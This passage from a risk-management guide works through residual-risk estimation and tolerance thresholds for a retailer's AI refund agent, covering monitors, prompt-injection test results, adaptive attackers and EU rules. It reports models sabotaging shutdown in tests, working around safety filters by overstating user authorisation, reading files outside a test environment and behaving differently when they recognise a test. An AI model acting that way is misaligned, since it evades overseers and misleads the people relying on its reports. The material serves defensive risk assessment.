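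Human approval works only if the case reaches a person and that person spots the problem. The system can guarantee the first step. IMDA recommends having the system enforce approval because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask, and it advises blocking the action by default when no approver is available. The second step depends on the reviewer's workload and on what the reviewer sees. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language before asking an engineer to approve them. At Stability Solutions, staff read outsiders' messages before the company's public-facing agent receives them, which can stop planted instructions at the source but would be impractical for 20,000 refund cases a month. A clerk who sees thirty unusual claims a day, with the evidence attached, may be the retailer's best control, but may add almost nothing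 when there are hundreds a day. A very low rate of overruling the agent would be one sign of this.

Instructions are the weakest kind of control. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, partly to see whether it would leave out personal details that the application didn't need. It included them in a significant number of cases. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. Clearer instructions may help with this fault and take little effort to write, but the team should give them no separate credit in the residual score. The refund agent was already following its instructions when staff sampled its cases and found a 0.5% error rate, so that rate already reflects their effect.

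### Controls that need the agent's cooperation

Some controls work only if the agent behaves in the way the control is supposed to ensure. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, which appeared in March 2026, makes this criticism of the Berkeley risk-management profile for agents. The post objects to three of the profile's recommendations:

- **Checkpoints:** the profile calls for human oversight after a certain time or number of calls to other systems, or when a request falls outside the agent's scope. By then, the post argues, the agent may already have made the decisions that matter.
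- **Shutdown:** the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100, yet according to the post it doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive such an agent. Stopping one agent also doesn't stop others to which it has passed work.
- **Scope limits:** the profile recommends fixed permissions, while acknowledging that an agent's scope can grow or shrink as it pursues its goal.

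An agent can get around a control without hostile intent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for its AI models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives some evidence from ordinary use. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Monitoring inside the company found that in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

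The criticism applies most to controls that run inside the agent or rely on its reports, and less to controls in the systems around it. If the payment system stops accepting the refund agent's credentials, the agent can't pay anyone, whatever it does. The post also overstates the difficulty of inserting checkpoints. It argues that agents that plan and use tools don't work in discrete steps, but each use of a tool is a discrete request, and the tool can hold that request until a person approves it. CodeBuddy does this for network requests and changes to files. It is harder to catch requests that look innocent individually but are harmful in combination.

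The profile does recommend safeguards against agents that circumvent shutdown, as Stanford Law School acknowledges. The post promotes its own catalogue of 48 controls as the remedy, including approval before sensitive actions, lists of permitted actions and dry runs that compare what the agent intends to do with what it may do. Someone still has to define "sensitive" and "permitted" in advance, and the post offers no test results. Its useful contribution is the idea of checking whether each control would still work if the agent were trying to avoid it. The refund agent's payment limit would still work, but a rule that lets the agent decide which cases go to staff would not.

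### Design, operation and what the control changes

A control's design determines what it could catch when working as intended, but what it catches in operation also depends on whether it runs on every live case and whether its alarms lead to action. Suppose the retailer adds a second model that reviews refunds and catches 80% of the wrong ones in tests. In live use it reviews only 90% of payments, because the system pays without it when it responds too slowly. It therefore catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of wrong refunds. The loss from errors falls from $8,000 to $2,240 a month, compared with $1,600 if the model had reviewed every payment. Holding each payment until the check finishes would close that gap but cause some delay for customers.

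Reading a control's settings isn't enough to show that it works. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, has an internal agent that should answer staff only from data they have the right to see. To test this, the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different rights across four areas of the business. From restricted accounts, the testers held long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden topics, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised staff. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

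The retailer can test a spending limit just as directly. Suppose the payment system should pay no more than $40,000 a day through the agent and suspend the agent when the total reaches that amount. In a copy of the system, testers would send payments until they reached the limit and confirm that the next one failed. They would then try to exceed the limit by issuing store credit, sending two payments at the same instant, and starting a series of payments just before midnight. If the count resets at midnight, a fraudster could take $39,000 just before midnight and $40,000 just after. Counting over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

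The team also needs to record whether each control changes likelihood or impact. The second model reduces the number of wrong refunds, but each one that gets through still costs $80 on average. The daily ceiling leaves the chance of a successful fraud at 5% a month and cuts the loss from $400,000 to at most $40,000. A different control might instead cut the chance to 0.5% a month. Both would reduce the expected loss to $2,000 a month, but with the second, a successful fraud would still cost $400,000. A single rating such as "90% effective" would make the two controls look equivalent.

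### Measuring how much a check catches

To measure what share of wrong refunds the second model catches, the team needs to test it on refunds already known to be wrong. The earlier sample of 2,000 cases contained only ten. If the model catches eight of them, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 44% and 97%, and the remaining loss could be between $200 and $4,400 a month. If it catches 160 out of 200, the estimate is still 80%, but the range narrows to about 74% to 85%, which puts the remaining loss between $1,200 and $2,100 a month.

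Finding 200 wrong refunds by sampling would take about 40,000 cases. The team can reach 200 sooner by altering real cases to make the refund wrong, for example by changing a tracking record to show that the parcel arrived. Errors created this way may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the team should report the two groups separately and give more weight to the natural errors as they accumulate.

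The test set should also include correct refunds, because an 80% catch rate means little without the number of correct payments the check blocks. Of the agent's 10,000 refunds a month, 9,900 are correct. If the second model wrongly blocks 2% of those, it delays 198 honest customers while stopping 80 wrong payments. The team could make the model less strict, but it would then catch fewer errors.

A check that works well for one agent may have little effect for another. Anthropic reports testing automatic probes that inspect tool outputs and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded. All four coding tests used the same attacking software.

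| Model and task | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer | 0.07% | 0.07% | None |

The probes cut successful attacks by four-fifths on one model and by one-fifth on another. The last row is based on only two successes in 2,800 attempts, too few to measure any reduction. Because the reduction varies between models, a supplier's figure for a safeguard is a reason to test the safeguard on the refund agent. The retailer can't enter the supplier's figure in its register as its own measurement.

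### What a test without failures proves

A clean test can rule out high failure rates, but teams often want to treat it as proof that a failure won't happen. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 representative cases without a serious mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the test rules out rates much above 1%, at the usual 95% confidence, but a rate close to 1% remains possible, which would mean about 200 failures in a month of 20,000 cases.

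The general formula sets the chance of a clean run equal to 5%. For *n* trials and a failure rate *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But an agent with the refund agent's actual error rate of 0.5% would pass a 300-case test without a single error about 22% of the time. Testing alone also can't establish very low rates. To show that the agent fails no more than once in 390,000 actions, the limit calculated earlier for keeping the monthly chance of a failure under 5%, the team would need almost 1.2 million trials without a failure. A payment limit enforced outside the model is an easier way to get the same assurance about large losses.

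The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the agent will meet. Repeating a case provides less evidence than adding a new one. In browser tests with its strongest safeguards, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Treating these as 1,100 separate trials would put the upper limit at about 0.3%. But the ten attempts in a scenario are similar, so it is safer to count 110 trials, which gives 2.7%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, even if future attacks resembled the tested ones.

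### Attackers who adapt

The zero-failure limit applies to cases that arrive more or less at random, such as honest customers' complaints. Future attacks will differ from the tested ones, because fraudsters look for whatever the tests missed. A method that causes one failure in 100,000 random cases can succeed every time for a fraudster who repeats it.

How often attacks on Fable 5.1 succeed depends heavily on the attacker. One benchmark, run by the security company Gray Swan, uses a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks that had worked against various models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time across all scenarios and 0.3% of the time in the coding scenarios. But when Gray Swan trained attacking software on 40 coding scenarios and ran it on the same ones, 56.87% of its attempts succeeded. Neither test used the probes. With the probes on, the trained attacker still succeeded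 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic describes the second test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who could practise on the exact scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know the target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch, so neither number measures the chance that someone will defraud the retailer. The fixed collection probably understates the danger from a determined attacker, and Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can create a false sense of security. The trained software probably overstates the danger. Fixed benchmarks also change between editions. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, whereas the September report gives 4.8%, after Gray Swan added attacks and the testing set-up changed.

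The number of attempts also matters. VentureBeat reported February 2026 figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better, but the retailer can still treat blocking an account after several suspicious claims as a separate control, because it limits the number of attempts.

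The testers who attack a copy of the agent for the fraud estimate should therefore be free to change their approach after each failure. Alongside the estimate's one-in-five chance that an attempt succeeds, the team should record how long the testers had and how many attempts they made. *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust* (Mannix, 2026) similarly argues that the uncertainty in generative AI requires risk managers to be more adversarial. The team should also give more credit to controls that hold even when the attack works. For example, a fraudster who has complete control of the refund agent still can't take more than the payment system allows.

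### Models that recognise a test

Test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a review of the model's internal states found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, was 35%. The paper's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

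Those audits look for misconduct in staged situations, so the 43% doesn't apply to routine refund claims. But it does mean that an agent may do well on a test partly because it recognizes the test. The retailer can make this less likely by building its tests from real past cases and removing obvious signs of a test, such as a customer named "Test User". After launch, staff can check a random sample of live decisions. If the agent makes mistakes in 0.1% of test cases and 0.5% of live ones, the residual score should use 0.5%, even if the gap arose because the test cases were too easy.

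Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught some recent incidents that its internal evaluations had not, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. The retailer should at least have someone other than the agent's builders choose the test cases.

### Combining two checks

Suppose the retailer has two checks, each of which misses 10% of wrong refunds. Multiplying the percentages suggests that both miss only 1%. That is correct only if the checks fail independently. If they fail on the same cases, the second adds nothing and together they still miss 10%. The correct calculation is:

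Share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The second term can be far higher than the second check's overall miss rate. Two models may share a weakness if they were trained on similar data, and two copies of one model almost certainly will. Different models can also fail on the same case when they rely on the same evidence. If the carrier's data wrongly shows a parcel as undelivered, both models will approve the refund.

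The team can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same 200 wrong refunds. Suppose each check misses 20 refunds, and 12 of these are the same. The combined miss rate is then 12 in 200, or 6%, which is six times the 1% the team would get by multiplying the two miss rates. The team can't calculate the overlap from the supplier's figures for each check, or from figures from separate tests.

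Placing checks at different points makes them less likely to fail together. Anthropic's strongest safeguards pair the probes, which inspect what comes in, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions on the way out. An attack has to get past both, but only a test of the whole combination shows how often one attack can.

A control against one risk can increase another. Fable 5.1 has a filter against misuse for hacking that diverts the requests it flags to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, the filter diverted about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. On the fixed benchmark, however, diverted requests were no more vulnerable than the rest. The retailer should test its agent as it will run in practice, with every control switched on, and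 should include any substitute model that takes over when the main one is unavailable.

### The refund agent's residual risk

The retailer decides to add both the second model and the $40,000 daily ceiling. When the agent reaches the ceiling, the payment system suspends it until staff have investigated. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Inherent risk per month | Effect of the control | Residual risk per month |
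|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds by error | 100 × $80 = $8,000 | The second model catches 80% | 20 × $80 = $1,600 |
| Mass fraudulent refunds | 5% × $400,000 = $20,000 | The ceiling limits the loss to $40,000 | 5% × $40,000 = $2,000 |
| Total | $28,000 | | $3,600 |

The controls appear to remove 87% of the expected loss, but the second model's 80% catch rate might come from a test on easy cases. If the second model tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent and catches only 40% of the agent's real errors, 60 wrong refunds get through each month. These cost $4,800 and raise the total to $6,800. The register should show both totals until the team has enough natural errors to choose between them.

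The estimate includes no reduction in fraud risk from the second model, because a planted instruction that misleads the agent may mislead the second model too. Staff review of exceptions does not lower the estimate for either risk until the team has tested it. The ceiling counts as a control here because the inherent baseline did not include it.

The suspension matters as much as the ceiling. If staff simply switched the agent back on each morning and the fraud continued for three days, it could cost $120,000, and the expected loss from fraud would be $6,000 a month instead of $2,000. The ceiling could also leave customers waiting when there is no fraud. The agent normally pays out about $27,000 a day, but payouts on a busy day after a holiday could exceed $40,000. The retailer could raise the ceiling for the season, but that would also raise the possible loss.

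A patient fraudster could stay under the ceiling. Sixty false claims a day at $200 each would add $12,000, bringing an average day's payments to just under $39,000. After 30 days the fraudster would have taken $360,000, almost as much as in the original fraud, without triggering a suspension. The estimate of $3,600 leaves this out, and even a 1% chance of such a fraud each month would double the residual risk by adding another $3,600. Slow fraud needs its own entry in the register and a control that looks for patterns over several weeks, such as many new accounts claiming the maximum refund.

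## Setting tolerance thresholds

The retailer expects its refund agent to lose $3,600 a month with the tested controls in place, or $6,800 if the second model tends to miss the same mistakes as the agent. The retailer still has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to run at either level of loss. An appetite statement such as "low appetite for customer harm" is too vague to decide this, because one manager can read it as permission to launch and another as a reason to refuse. To turn the statement into tolerance thresholds, the retailer has to choose what to measure, over what period, what limit to set and what to do if the agent exceeds it.

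### From an appetite statement to limits

The refund agent needs limits of four kinds. The figures are illustrative.

| Kind of limit | Refund agent | Response when the agent crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5,000 a month | Staff take over the types of claim with the most errors until the estimate is back under the limit |
| Single event | $50,000 from any one cause | The agent stays off until staff have found the cause and fixed it |
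| Rate | At most 1 refusal in 200 is wrong | Staff decide every refusal |
| Absolute bar | The agent never changes a customer's bank details | The system blocks the attempt, and staff investigate it |

The two dollar limits protect the retailer but do almost nothing for customers, so the rate limit covers wrongful refusals as a share of all refusals. The agent refuses about 10,000 claims a month, so the limit allows 50 wrongful refusals. If the volume doubles, the limit allows 100. A retailer that considers 100 wronged customers unacceptable at any volume should also cap the number.

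An overall rate can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose 1,000 of the refused claims come from customers who write poor English, and the agent is wrong about 30 of those and 20 of the other 9,000. The total of 50 meets the limit, although the error rate is 3% for the first group and about 0.2% for everyone else. Applying the same limit to each group would expose the difference.

An absolute bar prohibits an action whatever its risk score. Such bars suit harm that money can't repair, or cases where the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. In IMDA's example from Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth but have no authority to make credit, onboarding or risk decisions. IMDA also advises against using the current form of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that launched with limited security controls, in systems that handle sensitive data or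 financial transactions.

A bar on an action works only if the system can enforce it. The system can't reliably enforce "never disclose an address" on an agent that reads addresses and writes emails, but it can enforce "never send email except to the address on the order" by having the email tool reject any other recipient. The list of bars should be short, since each one also gives up the benefit of the barred action. Bars need not be permanent. Dayos keeps its ticketing agent away from security changes, but plans to reconsider some of those actions once better safeguards have been shown to work in live use.

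### Why an average alone will not do

All four of these risks have the same expected loss:

| Event | Chance in a month | Loss | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ordinary wrong refunds | Near certain | $2,000 in total | $2,000 |
| Fraud stopped by a daily ceiling | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| Fraud with no ceiling | 0.5% | $400,000 | $2,000 |
| A disaster | 0.01% | $20 million | $2,000 |

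A retailer that looked only at the average would treat them alike, though the last could close the business. The $50,000 limit on a single event rules out the bottom two. That limit isn't enough on its own either, because an agent that made 1,000 unrelated wrong refunds a month would lose $80,000 without losing more than $200 at a time.

If the system can't cap the size of an event, the limit needs a probability as well as an amount. Nobody can guarantee that no loss will exceed $50,000, but the team can set a limit such as "less than a 1% chance in a year of a loss above $50,000", which it can estimate and compare with other risks.

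### The refund agent against its two dollar limits

The $3,600 estimate passes the expected-loss limit and the $6,800 estimate fails it. The difference between them is how many of the agent's own errors the second model catches, so the decision turns on whether the two fail together. Without the second model, errors cost $8,000 a month, and fraud adds $2,000 with the daily ceiling in place. The break-even catch rate, *c*, is therefore:

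8,000 × (1 − c) + 2,000 = 5,000, which gives c = 62.5%

The test on ten wrong refunds is inconclusive because its range, 44% to 97%, includes the break-even rate. The test on 200 has a range of 74% to 85%, which is entirely above that rate. This is enough to pass only if the 200 errors resemble the ones the agent actually makes.

The same calculation shows how far off the fraud estimate can be before the agent exceeds the limit. With an 80% catch rate, errors cost $1,600, which leaves $3,400 for fraud. At $40,000 per fraud, the agent stays within the limit as long as the monthly chance of fraud is no more than 8.5%. The retailer estimates 5%, so the agent would still be within the limit if the true chance were somewhat higher, but not if it were double.

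The single-event limit depends on the meaning of "event". If it means one day's losses, the $40,000 ceiling guarantees a pass. But a fraudster doesn't stop at midnight, so it makes more sense to count every loss from one cause until someone ends it. A fraud that the ceiling stops on its first day still passes. Two risks with their own entries in the register don't:

- The slow fraud that stays under the ceiling takes $12,000 a day, so staff would have to notice it within four days to keep the loss below $50,000.
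- A faulty update that makes the agent wrongly pay 10% of its cases would cost $160,000 in a month if the second model shared the fault. Staff would have about nine days.

The retailer needs a way to detect each of these in time before it can say that the agent meets the second limit.

Large losses can still be common when a deployment passes both limits. A 5% monthly chance of fraud means a 46% chance of at least one in a year, so the retailer should expect to lose $40,000 to a single fraud in nearly half of all years. Whoever signs for the residual risk should see this yearly estimate next to the monthly average. A month with a fraud will cost far more than the $5,000 limit, but that doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because the limit applies to the long-run average.

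### Choosing the number

Nothing in the calculation shows that $5,000 is the right limit. Organisations have several possible bases for the number, and each has a weakness.

A threshold based on past human performance is the easiest to defend. If the retailer's clerks used to lose about $5,000 a month through wrong refunds, an agent that loses less looks like an improvement. But the comparison requires a record of the clerks' errors, which many organisations never kept, and the threshold carries over any bad practice the clerks had. The comparison can also mislead even when the averages match, because an agent's errors may cluster where people's errors don't.

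The average loss from human staff can't justify a single-event loss limit for an agent, because one misreading by the agent affects all its cases. Suppose 20 clerks handle 1,000 cases each a month. In any month, each clerk has a 5% chance of misreading the refund policy and wrongly paying 10% of their cases, which loses $8,000. The clerks together lose an average of $8,000 a month. An agent that handles all 20,000 cases with the same 5% chance of misreading the policy has the same average loss, but it loses $160,000 in any month when it errs. The clerks would lose more than $50,000 in a month only if at least seven of them misread the policy, which happens about once in 30,000 months if they err independently. The agent would lose more than $50,000 in one month out of 20 on average. The real difference may be smaller, because clerks who work from the same badly worded memo will err together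 too.

A cost-benefit comparison bases the threshold on the business case. If a stricter check costs $1,200 a month and prevents $800 of losses, the retailer does without it and tolerates the $800. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, argues that judgments of acceptable risk should include costs and benefits, along with a test of reasonableness. The main objection to this method is that the retailer gets the benefit while customers may bear the harm.

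Reducing a risk as far as reasonably practicable is a stricter standard, familiar from British workplace safety law. Since a coal-mining case in 1949, courts there have taken it to mean that an employer must keep adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It would probably require the $1,200 check for the refund agent, since $1,200 isn't grossly more than $800. The standard sets no upper limit on risk, and an agent can remain dangerous after its owner has taken every practicable step, so it works best below a fixed maximum. As safeguards become cheaper, a risk that was tolerable last year may no longer be tolerable.

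Legal duties are a useful basis for a tolerance threshold because they apply whatever error rate the retailer prefers. Consumer law, for example, may entitle a customer to a refund. But the law seldom sets a numerical limit for an AI agent and may not cover some serious harms, so a retailer that uses compliance as its tolerance has set only the minimum.

The people who bear the harm know things that the retailer doesn't, such as how much a wrongly refused $150 matters to someone waiting for a winter coat. They also disagree with each other, and those who answer a survey may not be typical. Most will say no if asked whether they accept any wrong refusals. Asking about a real trade-off is more useful, such as whether they would wait two more days for a person to check a refusal. IMDA suggests partly getting around the disagreement by letting users set some of their own boundaries, such as requiring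 approval for purchases above an amount they choose.

The retailer can combine these bases because they suit different limits. It can take its minimum from the law, and set the rate limit and absolute bars after asking customers. Within those, it can set the expected-loss limit by weighing costs against benefits, and use the clerks' record to check that the result isn't absurd. It should base the single-event limit on what it can afford to lose.

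### How AI developers set tolerance

The companies that build the most capable AI models face the same task with much higher stakes. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve of them published frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone develop biological weapons. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, for example, describes two. High is for a model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical is for one that could introduce unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

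*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete process for setting thresholds would look like, based on an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues. A developer first sets a tolerance, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each threshold for a key risk indicator (KRI), such as a model's skill at hacking, with one for a key control indicator (KCI), such as the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block. When the KRI reaches its threshold, the KCI must meet its own. The developer has to show by risk modelling that each pair keeps the residual risk below the tolerance. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the developer pauses development or deployment.

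The refund agent shows how the pairs follow from the tolerance. After $2,000 for fraud, the $5,000 limit leaves $3,000 a month for errors. Here the KRI is the agent's error rate before the check, and the KCI is the share of errors that the second model catches:

| Agent's error rate reaches | Cost of errors before the check | Second model must catch at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of cases | $8,000 a month | 62.5% |
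| 1% | $16,000 | 81.3% |
| 2% | $32,000 | 90.6% |

If the agent's error rate rises to 1%, a second model that catches 80% of errors is no longer good enough, even though it works as well as before. The retailer then has to improve the check or stop the agent from paying refunds. The second model would still meet a fixed requirement set when the agent made fewer errors, so that requirement would not reveal the problem.

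Stelling and colleagues checked how close the twelve published frameworks come to the complete version. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion was scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

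The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that covers tolerance. Scores in that group ranged from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI. A developer that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored only 39% in that group, the lowest such maximum of the four groups.

None of the twelve developers stated its tolerance as severity times probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no acceptable probability. xAI set a lower threshold for misuse, at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and had no tolerance for loss of control. No developer set a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, and none fully justified its pairs. Almost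 none described seeking outside or public views on how much risk to accept.

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, as did Campos, so they gave these low scores by comparing the frameworks with their own organisation's ideal, which they call aspirational. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, one of those scored. The scores cover only published commitments, and a developer may do more in private or less than it promised. However, any reader can check that the probabilities are missing, and this finding doesn't depend on the scoring weights.

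### What changed in 2026

At least three of the twelve developers have revised or added to their frameworks since the assessment, and Anthropic made the largest change. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later versions, the latest dated 8 July. The new policy adds a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. According to Stelling and colleagues, it also drops the commitment to pause unilaterally. Their scores apply to the May 2025 version.

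Google DeepMind (2025) described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its risk assessment. On 17 April 2026, it added a new type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to show how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so the company's basic test is still qualitative.

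Developers give several reasons for avoiding numbers. Cohere left some risks out of its framework because studies of their likelihood lacked mature methods. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and set no acceptance criteria for them. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*, Anthropic became increasingly uncertain about when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a competitive disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

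*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, argues that the old commitments were never as binding as they seemed, because the company could always revise them and had said it might if competitors didn't follow. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* agrees that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Tolerances that depend on competitors' behaviour have the same problem, since each developer that relaxes its standard lowers the baseline for the rest.

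A qualitative threshold can still lead to a decision. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. A threshold worded this way takes effect when the developer can't show that the model is below it, so uncertainty leads to more caution. But the developer still judges what counts as ruling out a capability.

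The lack of history is a good reason not to put a precise probability on an AI-assisted epidemic. It matters less when setting numerical thresholds for safeguards, because developers already measure how often attacks get past them. It matters very little for the refund agent, which handles 20,000 similar cases a month.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9*, an official text that includes the July 2026 amendments, applies this test to each hazard as well as to the system overall, so a provider, usually the company that develops the system, can't offset one unacceptable hazard with low scores elsewhere. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give the organisations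 that use the system the information they need.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. A provider therefore can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The article doesn't define "acceptable" or give a number. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a limit on the provider's own financial losses would not satisfy the requirement.

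The Commission's original proposal would have applied the test to "any" residual risk, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called unworkable. The final wording, "relevant residual risk", is narrower but leaves the judgment open. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* looks to harmonised technical standards and further guidance to fill the gap. The standards are late, which is one reason lawmakers gave for postponing the rules.

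*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) applies the requirements to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those that fall under EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that its developer keeps rebuilding may soon lose the exemption.

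Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services under the stand-alone category. A retailer's agent that pays refunds for ordinary shopping probably falls outside it. If the retailer used an agent to screen job applicants, Article 9 would probably apply.

Separate rules cover the general-purpose models that many agents run on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission describes as voluntary. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The retailer isn't one of these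 providers, but the supplier of its model might be.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific than Article 9 about how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must justify why staying within those tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and may proceed only if both the individual risks and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code requires an estimate of probability and severity but accepts one in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", so a developer can sign the code without stating a numerical tolerance.

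The code also requires a safety margin, which would be useful for many systems besides the models the code covers. The margin must allow for changes in the source of the risk, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off. If the retailer kept a margin of $1,000, the refund agent's expected loss would have to stay under $4,000 a month, and the second model would have to catch at least 75% of errors. The test on 200 wrong refunds gives a best estimate of 80%, which meets that requirement. But the low end of the estimate's range is 74%, which would bring the expected loss to about $4,100. The retailer would therefore need a larger test or a better check before launch.

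## Naming owners and deciding what to do with the remaining risk

The two estimates of the refund agent's residual risk, $3,600 and $6,800 a month, fall on either side of the retailer's $5,000 limit. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may run before the retailer knows which estimate is right.

### Who does what

The risk owner answers for the losses and decides whether the agent runs. A control owner keeps one safeguard working, such as the daily payment ceiling. The builder designs and maintains the agent, and an independent reviewer with no stake in the launch checks everyone else's work. For the refund agent, the head of customer service is the natural risk owner, because that department benefits from quick refunds and could go back to using clerks. The builders shouldn't own the risk, even though they know the agent better, because they would be judging their own work and it isn't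 their place to decide how many wronged customers the retailer should accept.

Companies often separate these roles with the three lines model, which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA:

- **First line:** the managers who run the business and manage its risks. The risk owner, the control owners and the builder all belong here.
- **Second line:** specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions.
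- **Third line:** internal audit, which is independent of management and answers to the board.

The IIA published a new statement of the model on 8 July 2026 and kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). According to the earlier text, the second line is part of management and so is never fully independent. The retailer's risk team can review the agent before launch, but internal audit should therefore check later whether those reviews find anything. Auditors also decline to vouch for work they were recently responsible for, so an auditor who helped design the second model can't then certify it.

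IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divided the duties for a system of three agents that drafts research sections for internal reports.

| Role | PwC Singapore | Refund agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The use case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and answers for responsible use and human oversight | Head of customer service |
| Builder | The AI Factory team designs and maintains the system, and watches for model changes | AI engineering team |
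| Control owners | AI Factory runs the guardrails; the staff who use the drafts check and approve them | Payments manager for the daily ceiling; fraud manager for the second model |
| Specialist adviser | The technology risk team advises on risks, controls and access rights | Risk team, under the chief risk officer |
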